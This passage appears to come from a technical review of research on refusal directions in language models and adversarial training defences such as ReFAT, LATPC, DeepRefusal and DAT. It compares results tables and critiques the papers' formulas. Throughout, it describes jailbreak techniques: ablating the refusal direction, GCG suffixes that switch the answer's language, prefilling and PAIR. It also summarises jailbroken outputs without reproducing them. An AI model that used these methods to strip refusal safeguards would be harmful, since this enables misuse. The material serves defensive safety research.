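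Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse with the refusal direction removed, but GCG could still break it with prompts that led it to answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. They suggested that their harmless prompts, which were plain English instructions, were too uniform to give a direction that covers such contexts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes the original single-direction result as one that Arditi and colleagues first demonstrated in English.

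### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model has a direction that controls refusal, but there could be others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for directions that had the desired effects on refusal and changed harmless answers as little as possible.

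The directions found by search were somewhat more precise than the difference in means. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed and 56.7 with the search direction removed. Across seven models, using the search direction made this drop in score 40% smaller on average. The difference in means therefore seems to pick up some information that has little to do with refusal.

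Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones, each consisting of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of N perpendicular vectors b, apart from the zero vector. With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights λ can't be negative, because reversing a vector that strengthens refusal would weaken it. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate stopped improving after four dimensions.

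Several perpendicular directions do not necessarily reflect several mechanisms. Removing one leaves the others unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation and may add less along the others. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference-in-means direction or a perpendicular one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that roughly met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction alone.

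Input text can also affect these other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that both suppressed one independent direction and elicited a harmful answer. The suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did. Because the team optimised the suffixes to suppress the direction, the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks do the same. The directions may also be less distinct than they look, since the team used the same example answers to find all of them and generated the harmful answers by removing the difference-in-means direction.

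This weakens the case for defending a model against the loss of only one refusal direction, because an attacker who can't bypass refusal by suppressing that direction might suppress another.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Yu and colleagues described jailbreaks as making harmful requests look benign to the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. They compared activations in Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct and Qwen2-7B-instruct at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token, where Yu and colleagues had measured.

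In the first experiment, removing the template tokens after the instruction made the models refuse fewer AdvBench requests, even though the requests were the same.

| Model | Refused with template tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

This suggests that the models form much of the refusal signal while processing the template tokens. To see what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the last template token they resembled answered harmless ones. The refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The earlier position thus mainly reflects harmfulness, and the later one mainly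 reflects the decision to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position. To test its effect, they appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to an affirmative such as "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" could be either a correct answer or the start of a refusal.

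Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal without fully removing the harmfulness signal. The harmfulness signal also remained after fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful requests. A detector based on this signal identified harmful prompts about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for that task.

These findings leave the alignment that Yu and colleagues measured intact but change its interpretation, because at the last template token a jailbreak that suppresses refusal looks the same whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. They are also consistent with the suspicion that successful attacks look alike at that token because they all end in compliance.

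Whether researchers find one refusal direction or several also depends on which refusals they compare. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly similar across types of harmful request, while harmfulness directions varied more. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) covers 11 categories of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and reports a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals were more like one another than like the other kinds. Yet steering a model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while features specific to each category shape how the model phrases the refusal.

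## Training with the refusal direction removed (September 2024)

If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, removing that direction during training can imitate them without a search for an attack. Yu and colleagues use this idea in Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), which trains a model to refuse harmful requests with the direction removed from its activations. Targeted LAT runs PGD to find a separate perturbation for each request, whereas ReFAT computes one perturbation per layer from average activations and uses it for every harmful request, so the attack itself needs no backward passes.

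### The training procedure

The training set has 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat. Yu and colleagues added 150 examples from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write the answers. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Every four steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts. At each layer, compute the difference between the two average activations at the last token of the user's turn.
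2. Draw a batch of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.
3. With probability 0.5, remove each layer's direction from the activations of all the harmful requests in the batch, over the last 75% of the layers. Otherwise leave them alone.
4. Compute the loss on the refusals and on the helpful answers, and update the model.

The program recomputes the direction because training changes the activations, so a direction computed from the original model could become outdated. After training, the model runs with the direction left in.

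Let z be 1 when the program removes the direction and 0 when it doesn't. Let H(x) be the activations for prompt x at all layers, R the refusal directions at those layers, D_r the harmful requests with refusals and D_u the harmless ones with helpful answers. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[z\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x)-R) + (1-z)\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big]$$

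The printed equations omit the logarithms, but the text describes a negative log-likelihood, which is the usual fine-tuning loss. The term over D_r is the toward loss from refusal training, and the term over D_u is the utility loss. ReFAT has no away loss, so unlike R2D2, C-AdvUL and targeted LAT, it needs no harmful answers to train on.

ReFAT also has no bound ε. The size of the perturbation depends on how far apart the model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts, so the developer does not have to choose a bound that would be hard to justify for activations. However, ReFAT gives up the min-max guarantee, because it trains against one perturbation per layer and does not check for a worse one nearby.

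### What the program subtracts

The notation H(x) − R is ambiguous. In the earlier toy example, harmful prompts had a mean activation of (4, 1) and harmless prompts a mean of (1, 1), a difference of (3, 0). The loss and the pseudocode both subtract this whole difference, which takes the activation (5, 2) to (2, 2). When Yu and colleagues attack their models in testing, they instead use an ablation that resets the first number to the harmless average, which takes (5, 2) to (1, 2).

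| Activation of a harmful request | Subtracting the mean difference | Zeroing the component | Resetting it to the harmless average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |

Subtraction shifts every request down by the same amount, so a request that looked more harmful than average still does. Resetting is the more thorough attack because it erases those differences.

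Their prose suggests that they zeroed the component instead. They say they left the harmless average out of the training step because computing it slowed training and hardly improved the results. Without that term, the ablation formula zeroes the component and gives (0, 2).

The choice between zeroing and subtracting matters more when the operation is repeated at many layers. Zeroing a component a second time removes only what the layer in between has added. Subtracting (3, 0) at two successive layers would turn (5, 2) into (−1, 2) if the first subtraction carries forward in the residual stream. Over some two dozen layers, the activation would end up far outside its normal range. A program could avoid this by setting each layer's activation to its undisturbed value minus that layer's direction, but the formula doesn't specify this. The code would show how the operation was implemented, but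 Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found no public release and had to reimplement ReFAT from its description.

The ambiguity matters because the program perturbs only harmful requests. If it zeroes the component, harmful requests have a value of 0 in the toy example, while unperturbed harmless ones average 1. The model could learn to refuse whenever the value along the direction is unusual, and so do well against ablation without learning any other way to recognise harm. Subtraction without accumulation makes this shortcut harder to learn because it gives harmful requests the same average value as harmless ones.

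In that case the two averages are equal in every dimension, because the subtracted vector is the entire difference between them. Any linear score at that layer and token then has the same average for both groups. The model also can't simply move the signal to another direction at the same token. If training shifted the harmful average to (4, 5), the next recomputation would give a difference of (3, 4) and remove that.

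To refuse, the model has to use something that the averages at that token don't capture. It could use how activations vary around their average, or it could use other tokens. H(x) covers only the last token of the user's turn, so attention can still bring in information from the instruction. Zhao and colleagues later found the clearest signal of harmfulness at the last instruction token. Yu and colleagues did not examine which of the two their trained models used.

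### Settings and search

Yu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on three chat models with these settings:

| Setting | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with the direction removed | 8 to 32 | 7 to 28 |
| Batch size | 32 | 8 |
| Adapter rank | 128 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |

The main text gives a rank of 64 for all three models. If a batch of 32 means 32 harmful requests, one pass takes about 156 steps, and the program recomputes the direction about 39 times. Training for more than one pass made the models overfit and raised the average attack success rate.

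To choose these settings, Yu and colleagues tried four removal probabilities (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and four ranges of layers (all, the last 75%, the last 50% and the last 25%). They scored the variants on only 40 AdvBench requests to save computation, so one request changes a success rate by 2.5 points. Removing the direction from the last 75% or the last 50% of layers often gave the most stable training. A probability of 0.5 best balanced safety on attacked and unattacked requests. This makes sense, since always removing the direction would never train the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests with the direction intact.

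Recomputing the direction has less support. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) later tested a similar method on the same Llama model. One fixed direction for all layers gave a better balance of robustness and general ability than either a separate direction for each layer or directions recomputed during training.

### Does the direction approximate the worst perturbation?

The argument for skipping the search is that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. Yu and colleagues tested this claim on HarmBench requests that each model refused when asked directly. For each request, they ran the model 100 times, each time injecting a different vector of length 1 into the residual stream across all layers. One vector was the refusal direction from a given layer, and the other 99 were random. They ranked the vectors by how much each one reduced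 the model's safety.

The quantity they describe is the log-likelihood ratio between the refusal y_r and the compliant answer y_c under a perturbation δ:

$$S(\delta) = \log \frac{p(y_r \mid H+\delta)}{p(y_c \mid H+\delta)} = \log p(y_r \mid H+\delta) - \log p(y_c \mid H+\delta)$$

A successful attack lowers S. The intended score for the direction is its rank, averaged over requests:

$$\text{rank} = 1 + \text{number of random } \delta \text{ with } S(\delta) \ge S(-\hat r)$$

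A rank of 100 means every random vector left the model at least as safe as removing the refusal direction did. A direction no better than random would have an average rank of 50.5.

The printed formulas differ from this in two places. Equation 6 divides one logarithm by the other instead of taking the logarithm of the ratio. Because logarithms of probabilities are negative, the printed quantity moves the wrong way, as the made-up probabilities from the LAT example show:

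| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Intended score | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.04 |
| After the attack | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.25 | 4.51 |

An attacker who minimised the printed score, as Equation 7 requires, would make the model refuse more. Equation 8 then adds the refusal direction to the activations, whereas the attack removes it. The direction points from harmless to harmful, so adding it strengthens refusal.

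These two errors cancel out. Adding the direction makes refusal more likely, which lowers the printed score, so the direction still ranks high. The published result could therefore have come from code that follows either the intended calculation or the printed one. Code with only one of the errors would have ranked the direction near the bottom. If the code followed the printed calculation, the test measured how strongly adding the direction raises refusal. The finding would probably still hold, because adding and subtracting a vector have roughly opposite effects when the perturbation is small.

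Yu and colleagues report that directions from the last few layers came close to the worst case in all three models. But comparing them with random vectors is a weak test of this. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Its cosine similarity with the true worst direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the best of 99 random vectors reaches only about 0.04. If the score changes roughly linearly, a direction that does 5% as much damage as the worst perturbation will usually beat all 99. A perturbation of the same length found by PGD, which is what LAT trains against, would have been a much stronger comparison.

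The layers also pose a problem for the argument, because Jermyn had wanted to bar the attacker from the last few. A direction from those layers may mostly separate the opening words of a refusal from those of an answer. ReFAT removes directions from about the eighth layer onwards, including many layers where the evidence of near-optimality is weaker.

Using the perturbation as an attack gives better evidence that it is strong. Ablating the refusal direction succeeded 53.3%, 85.6% and 92.8% of the time against the three original models, more often than any of the four text-based jailbreaks in the same tests. A search might still find a stronger attack.

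### Results on three models

The main evaluation used 400 requests, 200 of the shorter ones from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench. Yu and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, handwritten templates and the ablation attack, and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 2 and a StrongREJECT classifier. For PAIR, they used an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, as the attacker instead of GPT-4, and reported that the attack's success rate did not differ significantly from that in earlier studies.

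The comparison includes R2D2, embedding-space training and refusal training (RT), which sets the removal probability to zero. These baselines were retrained on the same data, including the XSTest examples, with harmful answers from an uncensored model for the methods that need them. LAT appears only for Llama-3. R2D2 is missing for Gemma because training was unstable and ran into memory problems. The last six columns are attack success rates in per cent.

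| Model and training | MT-Bench | MMLU | Plain | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 7.24 | 65.9 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| RT | 6.85 | 65.0 | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 6.66 | 64.4 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| Embedding-space | 6.94 | 65.0 | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
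| LAT | 6.54 | 63.8 | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2 | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 7.02 | 58.9 | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| RT | 6.70 | 58.2 | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 6.97 | 57.2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| Embedding-space | 6.85 | 57.6 | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
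| ReFAT | 6.94 | 58.2 | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 6.60 | 52.0 | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| RT | 6.46 | 52.4 | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
| Embedding-space | 6.50 | 50.9 | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 6.53 | 52.4 | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

ReFAT differs from refusal training only in removing the refusal direction during training, so this comparison is the cleanest. GCG's success rate was 28.3% after refusal training and 13.3% after ReFAT in Llama-3, 57.5% and 16.6% in Mistral, and 54.7% and 11.6% in Gemma. PAIR's success rate fell by at least half in each model. Perturbing the activations clearly helped, but the table includes no run that removed a random direction, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of direction.

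ReFAT also compared best with the other adversarial methods on PAIR, where it had the lowest attack success rate in all three models. On Mistral, the rate was 21.8% for ReFAT, 39.5% for R2D2 and 45.7% for embedding-space training.

On Llama-3, the ranking of the methods depended on the attack. Against GCG, LAT had the lowest attack success rate at 9.06%, followed by embedding-space training at 11.8% and ReFAT at 13.3%. Against PAIR, the rates were 11.5% for ReFAT, 16.1% for embedding-space training and 20.7% for LAT. Averaged over the four text-based attacks, the methods were close, at 7.8% for ReFAT, 9.0% for LAT and 9.2% for embedding-space training. AutoDAN and the templates do little to distinguish the methods on this model, because they succeeded less often against the original Llama-3 than plain requests did.

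The gap was wider on Mistral, where the same average was 18.4% for ReFAT and about 27% for both R2D2 and embedding-space training. Mistral was by far the most vulnerable of the three models before defence training. AutoDAN still succeeded 28.5% of the time against the ReFAT-trained Mistral, slightly more often than against the R2D2 version.

ReFAT's results were weaker on harmful requests with no attack. In Llama-3, 7.60% of these requests succeeded after ReFAT, compared with 4.91% after refusal training, perhaps because ReFAT does half of its training on refusals with activations that ordinary requests never produce. The two methods were level in Gemma, and ReFAT did better in Mistral.

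The trained models kept most of their general ability. ReFAT lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points and MT-Bench scores by at most 0.26, and its over-refusal on held-out XSTest requests was close to that of refusal training. LAT lowered MMLU scores by 2.1 points and MT-Bench scores by 0.70.

### How fair the comparison is

Yu and colleagues lacked the resources to train their own LAT model, so the LAT row comes from one that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. That model had been trained on different requests, refusals and harmless conversations, without the XSTest examples, and its training combined LAT with embedding-space training. The differences between the LAT and ReFAT rows therefore reflect the training data as well as the method.

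The released model also looks weaker here than in its developers' own tests, where PAIR succeeded less than 10% of the time and GCG less than 3%, whichever judge scored the answers. Some gap is to be expected because the requests, judges and attacker model all differ. Similarly, GCG succeeded against R2D2 more than 22% of the time in this comparison but less than 7% in the earlier tests. Yu and colleagues chose ReFAT's settings by searching on the models in question, but kept the default settings for R2D2 and embedding-space training because small changes often caused severe damage. They acknowledged that a more careful search might improve the results of every method.

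ReFAT's advantage is even larger against the ablation attack. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 10.4% of the time against ReFAT, 36.5% against embedding-space training and 45.0% against LAT. But ReFAT was trained on nearly the same perturbation. The attack differs only in computing the direction from AdvBench and Alpaca instead of the training data, and in resetting the component instead of subtracting the mean difference. The test also can't distinguish a model that learned other ways to recognise harm from one that only learned to refuse when the direction looks odd.

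Removing the refusal direction requires access to the model's activations or weights, so users can't do it by writing a prompt. The attack matters mainly for open-weight models, whose owners can remove the direction permanently. Even in this favourable setting, the protection was partial. After ReFAT, the attack success rate rose from 5.79% on plain requests to 21.1% under ablation in Mistral, and from 5.17% to 18.8% in Gemma, so refusal in those models still depended considerably on the direction. Brugere and colleagues argue that methods of this kind leave harmful and harmless activations separable, which lets an attacker estimate a new direction from the trained model.

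Chance could account for some of the smaller differences. GCG's success rate was 13.3% against ReFAT and 9.06% against LAT, but with 400 requests, that gap has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone, so it is suggestive at best. The PAIR gap, 11.5% to 20.7%, is over three standard errors. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs. Brugere and colleagues note that the original evaluation did not measure this variation, which can be large, as it was for refusal training in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments.

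A fairer comparison came only in 2026, when Brugere and colleagues trained eight models with each method. On five of the eight, ReFAT scored lower than the undefended model on a composite of safety, answer quality and general knowledge. However, their tests focused on attacks that edit the weights, and their version of ReFAT used different training data.

### How the trained model refuses, and when it fails

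Yu and colleagues compared Llama-3's answers before and after ReFAT, with the refusal direction ablated in both models. When asked how to steal someone's identity, the original model began "A sneaky question!" and listed the steps. The trained model opened with a similarly chatty remark about an "old 'don't do this' alert", but then declined. Without the ablation, both models gave a stock refusal from the first word.

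The ablation thus still affected how the trained model began its response, but no longer determined whether it complied. This suggests that ReFAT teaches a model to refuse even after a friendly opening, which should help against prefilling. The evaluation did not include prefilling, though, so it is uncertain whether this ability would carry over. In these examples the model wrote the opening itself and never promised instructions, whereas a prefilling attacker can choose words that commit the model to an answer.

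One of the GCG prompts that still jailbroke the trained model contained the word "italiano" among gibberish. The model apologised in Italian for any offence, then supplied code for getting past a web application's security checks. Another suffix included a request for "mundane Indonesian speech", and the model explained how to exploit a server vulnerability in casual English, addressing the user as "bro". The heading above these answers labels them as given under ablation, but the caption and text attribute the failures to GCG alone.

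*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that refusal directions are surprisingly similar across languages, but that in many languages other than English the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones only weakly or inconsistently. The remedy that Yu and colleagues proposed, computing the direction from more varied prompts, assumes that the direction differs between languages. A better estimate of the direction would not strengthen the separation, but training on harmful requests and refusals in many languages might.

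The multilingual failures described in *Minionese* fall into two types. In some languages the model barely detects the harm, and in others it detects the harm but the refusal signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. ReFAT is better suited to the second type, because it trains the model to refuse when the refusal signal is missing but other evidence of harm remains. It can do little where that evidence is absent. The Italian example doesn't fit neatly into either type, since the request was in English and only the answer changed language. If the refusals in the training data were all in English, the model may have learned to refuse mainly in English, and a suffix that changes the language of the answer would then make a refusal less likely.

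## Training against several directions and several harmful behaviours (2025 to 2026)

ReFAT trains a model against one perturbation per layer, which is the same for every harmful request. Targeted LAT computes a new perturbation for each request, but always to elicit one prepared harmful answer. Several teams have since argued that real jailbreaks produce a wider range of internal states than these methods cover. They changed which dimensions, layers and tokens to perturb, which prompts to start from, and whether to target a particular answer.

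### Selecting dimensions and correcting over-refusal

In the preprint *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, first posted in January 2025, Yi, Li and colleagues objected that ReFAT treats every dimension of the activation as equally important to safety. They also wanted to reduce the over-refusal that adversarial training tends to cause.

Their method, LATPC, starts from pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. For each pair it takes the difference between the two activations at the last token. It then computes the mean and variance of these differences in every dimension and keeps the 30% of dimensions with the lowest variance, on the reasoning that a difference that hardly varies between pairs is a dependable sign of harm. During training, the program subtracts part of the mean difference in those dimensions only:

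$$h' = h - \lambda\, M \odot \bar D$$

Here D̄ is the mean difference, M is 1 for the chosen dimensions and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ is 0.6. In Llama-3-8B this happens at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Targeted LAT attacks the same layers.

The selection rule ignores the size of the mean difference. If the differences over three pairs are 5, 1 and 3 in one dimension, 2, 2 and 2 in a second, and 0, 0 and 0 in a third, the rule ranks the last two above the first, although the third carries no information about harm and the first has the largest mean. In one passage, Yi and colleagues describe the rule as picking the dimensions that vary most, which contradicts their formulas. In their tests, robustness improved as they raised the share of dimensions they kept, up to about 80%, so the case for discarding most of them is weak.

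To reduce over-refusal, LATPC corrects activations while the model is running. At each layer, a linear classifier learns to tell ordinary harmless requests from "pseudo-harmful" ones, which are harmless but sound dangerous. If the predicted probability of "pseudo-harmful" exceeds a threshold near zero, LATPC shifts the activation just far enough to bring the probability down to the threshold. With weights (3, 4), an activation of (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.01, the classifier's log-odds score must fall from 7 to about −4.6, so the activation moves 11.6/5 ≈ 2.3 units in the direction opposite to the weights. An attacker would use the same kind of shift to lower a linear refusal score.

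Yi and colleagues state that the correction applies only to pseudo-harmful requests. Nothing in the formula ensures this, because the classifier never learns what a truly harmful request looks like. The results for Adaptive Attack, which combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens, are accordingly hard to predict:

| Model | Attack success, no correction | Attack success, with correction | Over-refusal, no correction | Over-refusal, with correction |
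|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.9% | 13.8% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.7% | 26.4% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

The correction reduced over-refusal in all three models. In Mistral it also more than doubled the attack's success rate, as expected if the correction moves some harmful requests towards the harmless side. In Llama-3 the attack became much less successful, which this mechanism doesn't explain. The Llama-3 figures are also uncertain, since other tables in the same paper give 30.8% for what seems to be the same attack and 26.2% for over-refusal.

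Without the correction, LATPC was only moderately better than ReFAT against this attack on Llama-3, which succeeded 67.9% of the time against LATPC and 88.1% against ReFAT. The success rate against targeted LAT was 12.9% with no correction. PAIR succeeded 11.3% of the time against targeted LAT, 17.0% against LATPC and 23.9% against ReFAT. LATPC had its clearest lead on Mistral, where PAIR succeeded 37.7% of the time against it and 72.3% against ReFAT. On Qwen2-7B, PAIR still succeeded 73.6% of the time against LATPC, compared with 84.2% against the original model. Selecting dimensions therefore looks like a modest improvement on ReFAT at best.

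### Removing the direction at random layers and tokens

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Findings of EMNLP 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which still uses the refusal direction in training but removes it in many more places. The paper identifies two weaknesses in existing defences. Refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so an attacker can bypass it by prefilling the opening. Refusal also still depends on a direction that an attacker with access to the activations can remove.

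They compute one direction before training, using the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues. Then, at each layer l and token t, the program applies

$$h_t' = h_t - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat r \hat r^{\top} h_t$$

where Q and M are each 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It therefore zeroes the component at any given layer and token about a quarter of the time. It does this for the output of the attention part, the output of the MLP and the residual stream, and it includes the tokens of the answer, which ReFAT leaves alone.

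Some training examples also begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. This trains the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, as it would need to do under a prefilling attack. The published algorithm also ablates the direction in the harmless examples, so the model can't simply learn to refuse whenever the direction is ablated, as a model trained with ReFAT may do.

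The team tested the design on Llama-3-8B by changing one part of it at a time. The ablation attack uses a refusal direction computed from the model under test, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. Attack success rates are percentages.

| Version | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation attack | Prefilling | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1 | 24.0 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 6.89 |
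| Harmful openings only | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 3.0 | 6.28 |
| LAT | 49.2 | 2.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 6.52 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.94 |
| DeepRefusal without harmful openings | 5.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 83.7 | 5.62 |
| DeepRefusal with a separate direction per layer | 6.7 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 0.4 | 6.07 |
| DeepRefusal with recomputed directions | 7.5 | 14.0 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 5.09 |

Training with the direction removed but without the harmful openings did not protect against prefilling, which still succeeded 83.7% of the time. ReFAT's answers, which start friendly and then refuse, therefore seem unlikely to protect against prefilling either. Training with only the harmful openings stopped prefilling but left the other attacks largely effective.

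A single fixed direction did far better than separate directions per layer or recomputed directions, both of which ReFAT uses. The developers found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the test of both causing and preventing refusal. But they compared the versions on only one model, apparently training each version once. The version with recomputed directions also lost its resistance to prefilling, which the choice of direction should barely affect, so that run may have gone wrong in some other way. The team did not test ReFAT itself, which perturbs only harmful requests.

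The ablation attack finds its direction by the same procedure used to find the fixed training direction, which could also favour the defence. The team therefore attacked the model with directions found in other ways, including the independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues. These attacks succeeded between 46.8% and 90.6% of the time against the original Llama-3 and at most 1.3% of the time after training. This is fairly strong evidence that the model learned to withstand more than the loss of one vector.

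The results varied across models. After training, the ablation attack still succeeded 36.9% of the time against Llama-2-7B, and CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time against Mistral. Training made translated requests succeed less often in all five languages tested and on all four models. On Llama-3, for example, the success rate in Tamil fell from 20.2% to 0.5%. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points, though refusal training alone caused much of that loss.

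Raising the removal probability from 0.3 to 0.5 cut GCG's success rate from 22% to 2% and the ablation attack's from 73.5% to 3.3%. Raising it to 1 added little protection and increased over-refusal from 28.5% to 49.5%.

### Generating prompts from harmful answers

LATPC and DeepRefusal vary the perturbation but start from a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argued in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, a February 2026 preprint, that the list is the problem. A model can resist an optimised suffix and still answer a harmful request rephrased in the past tense. Such a prompt is natural text missing from the training set, and small perturbations around the prompts in the set may never reach it.

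Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary chat model learns to predict an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together by filling in gaps in text, so it can also work backwards from an answer to prompts that would plausibly lead to it. DAT uses this in four steps:

1. Take the opening of a harmful answer for one of the behaviours in the HarmBench training set.
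2. Have the diffusion model fill in 1,000 different prompts that fit this answer.
3. Try each prompt on the model that is to receive the defence, score the answers with the StrongREJECT judge and keep the 16 most effective prompts. This gives 1,600 prompts in total.
4. Train on those prompts with continuous attacks on the token embeddings, as in C-AdvUL.

With x as a generated prompt, y as the harmful answer and y_r as the refusal, the loss is

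$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_{KL}$$

The generator covers differences between prompts, and the search over δ covers small changes around each one. L_KL is the same KL loss on harmless conversations that targeted LAT uses. Hu and colleagues set the bound on δ so high that it has no effect, so only the number of attack steps (20 for Llama-3-8B) limits the search. DAT is therefore a form of embedding-space training with better prompts, rather than a form of LAT.

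They also prove a bound. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of at most η (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that do not overlap), then

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\eta$$

where R is the expected loss under attack. With M = 5 and η = 0.1, for example, the two risks differ by at most 1. However, nobody can measure η for natural language. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the theorem does not describe the actual training set. It explains why a good generator should help but can't show that this one is good enough.

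The tests used 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled and recapitalised versions of a request, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model, as DAT does in training. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack succeeded. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Inpainting | Any attack |
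|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding-space training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

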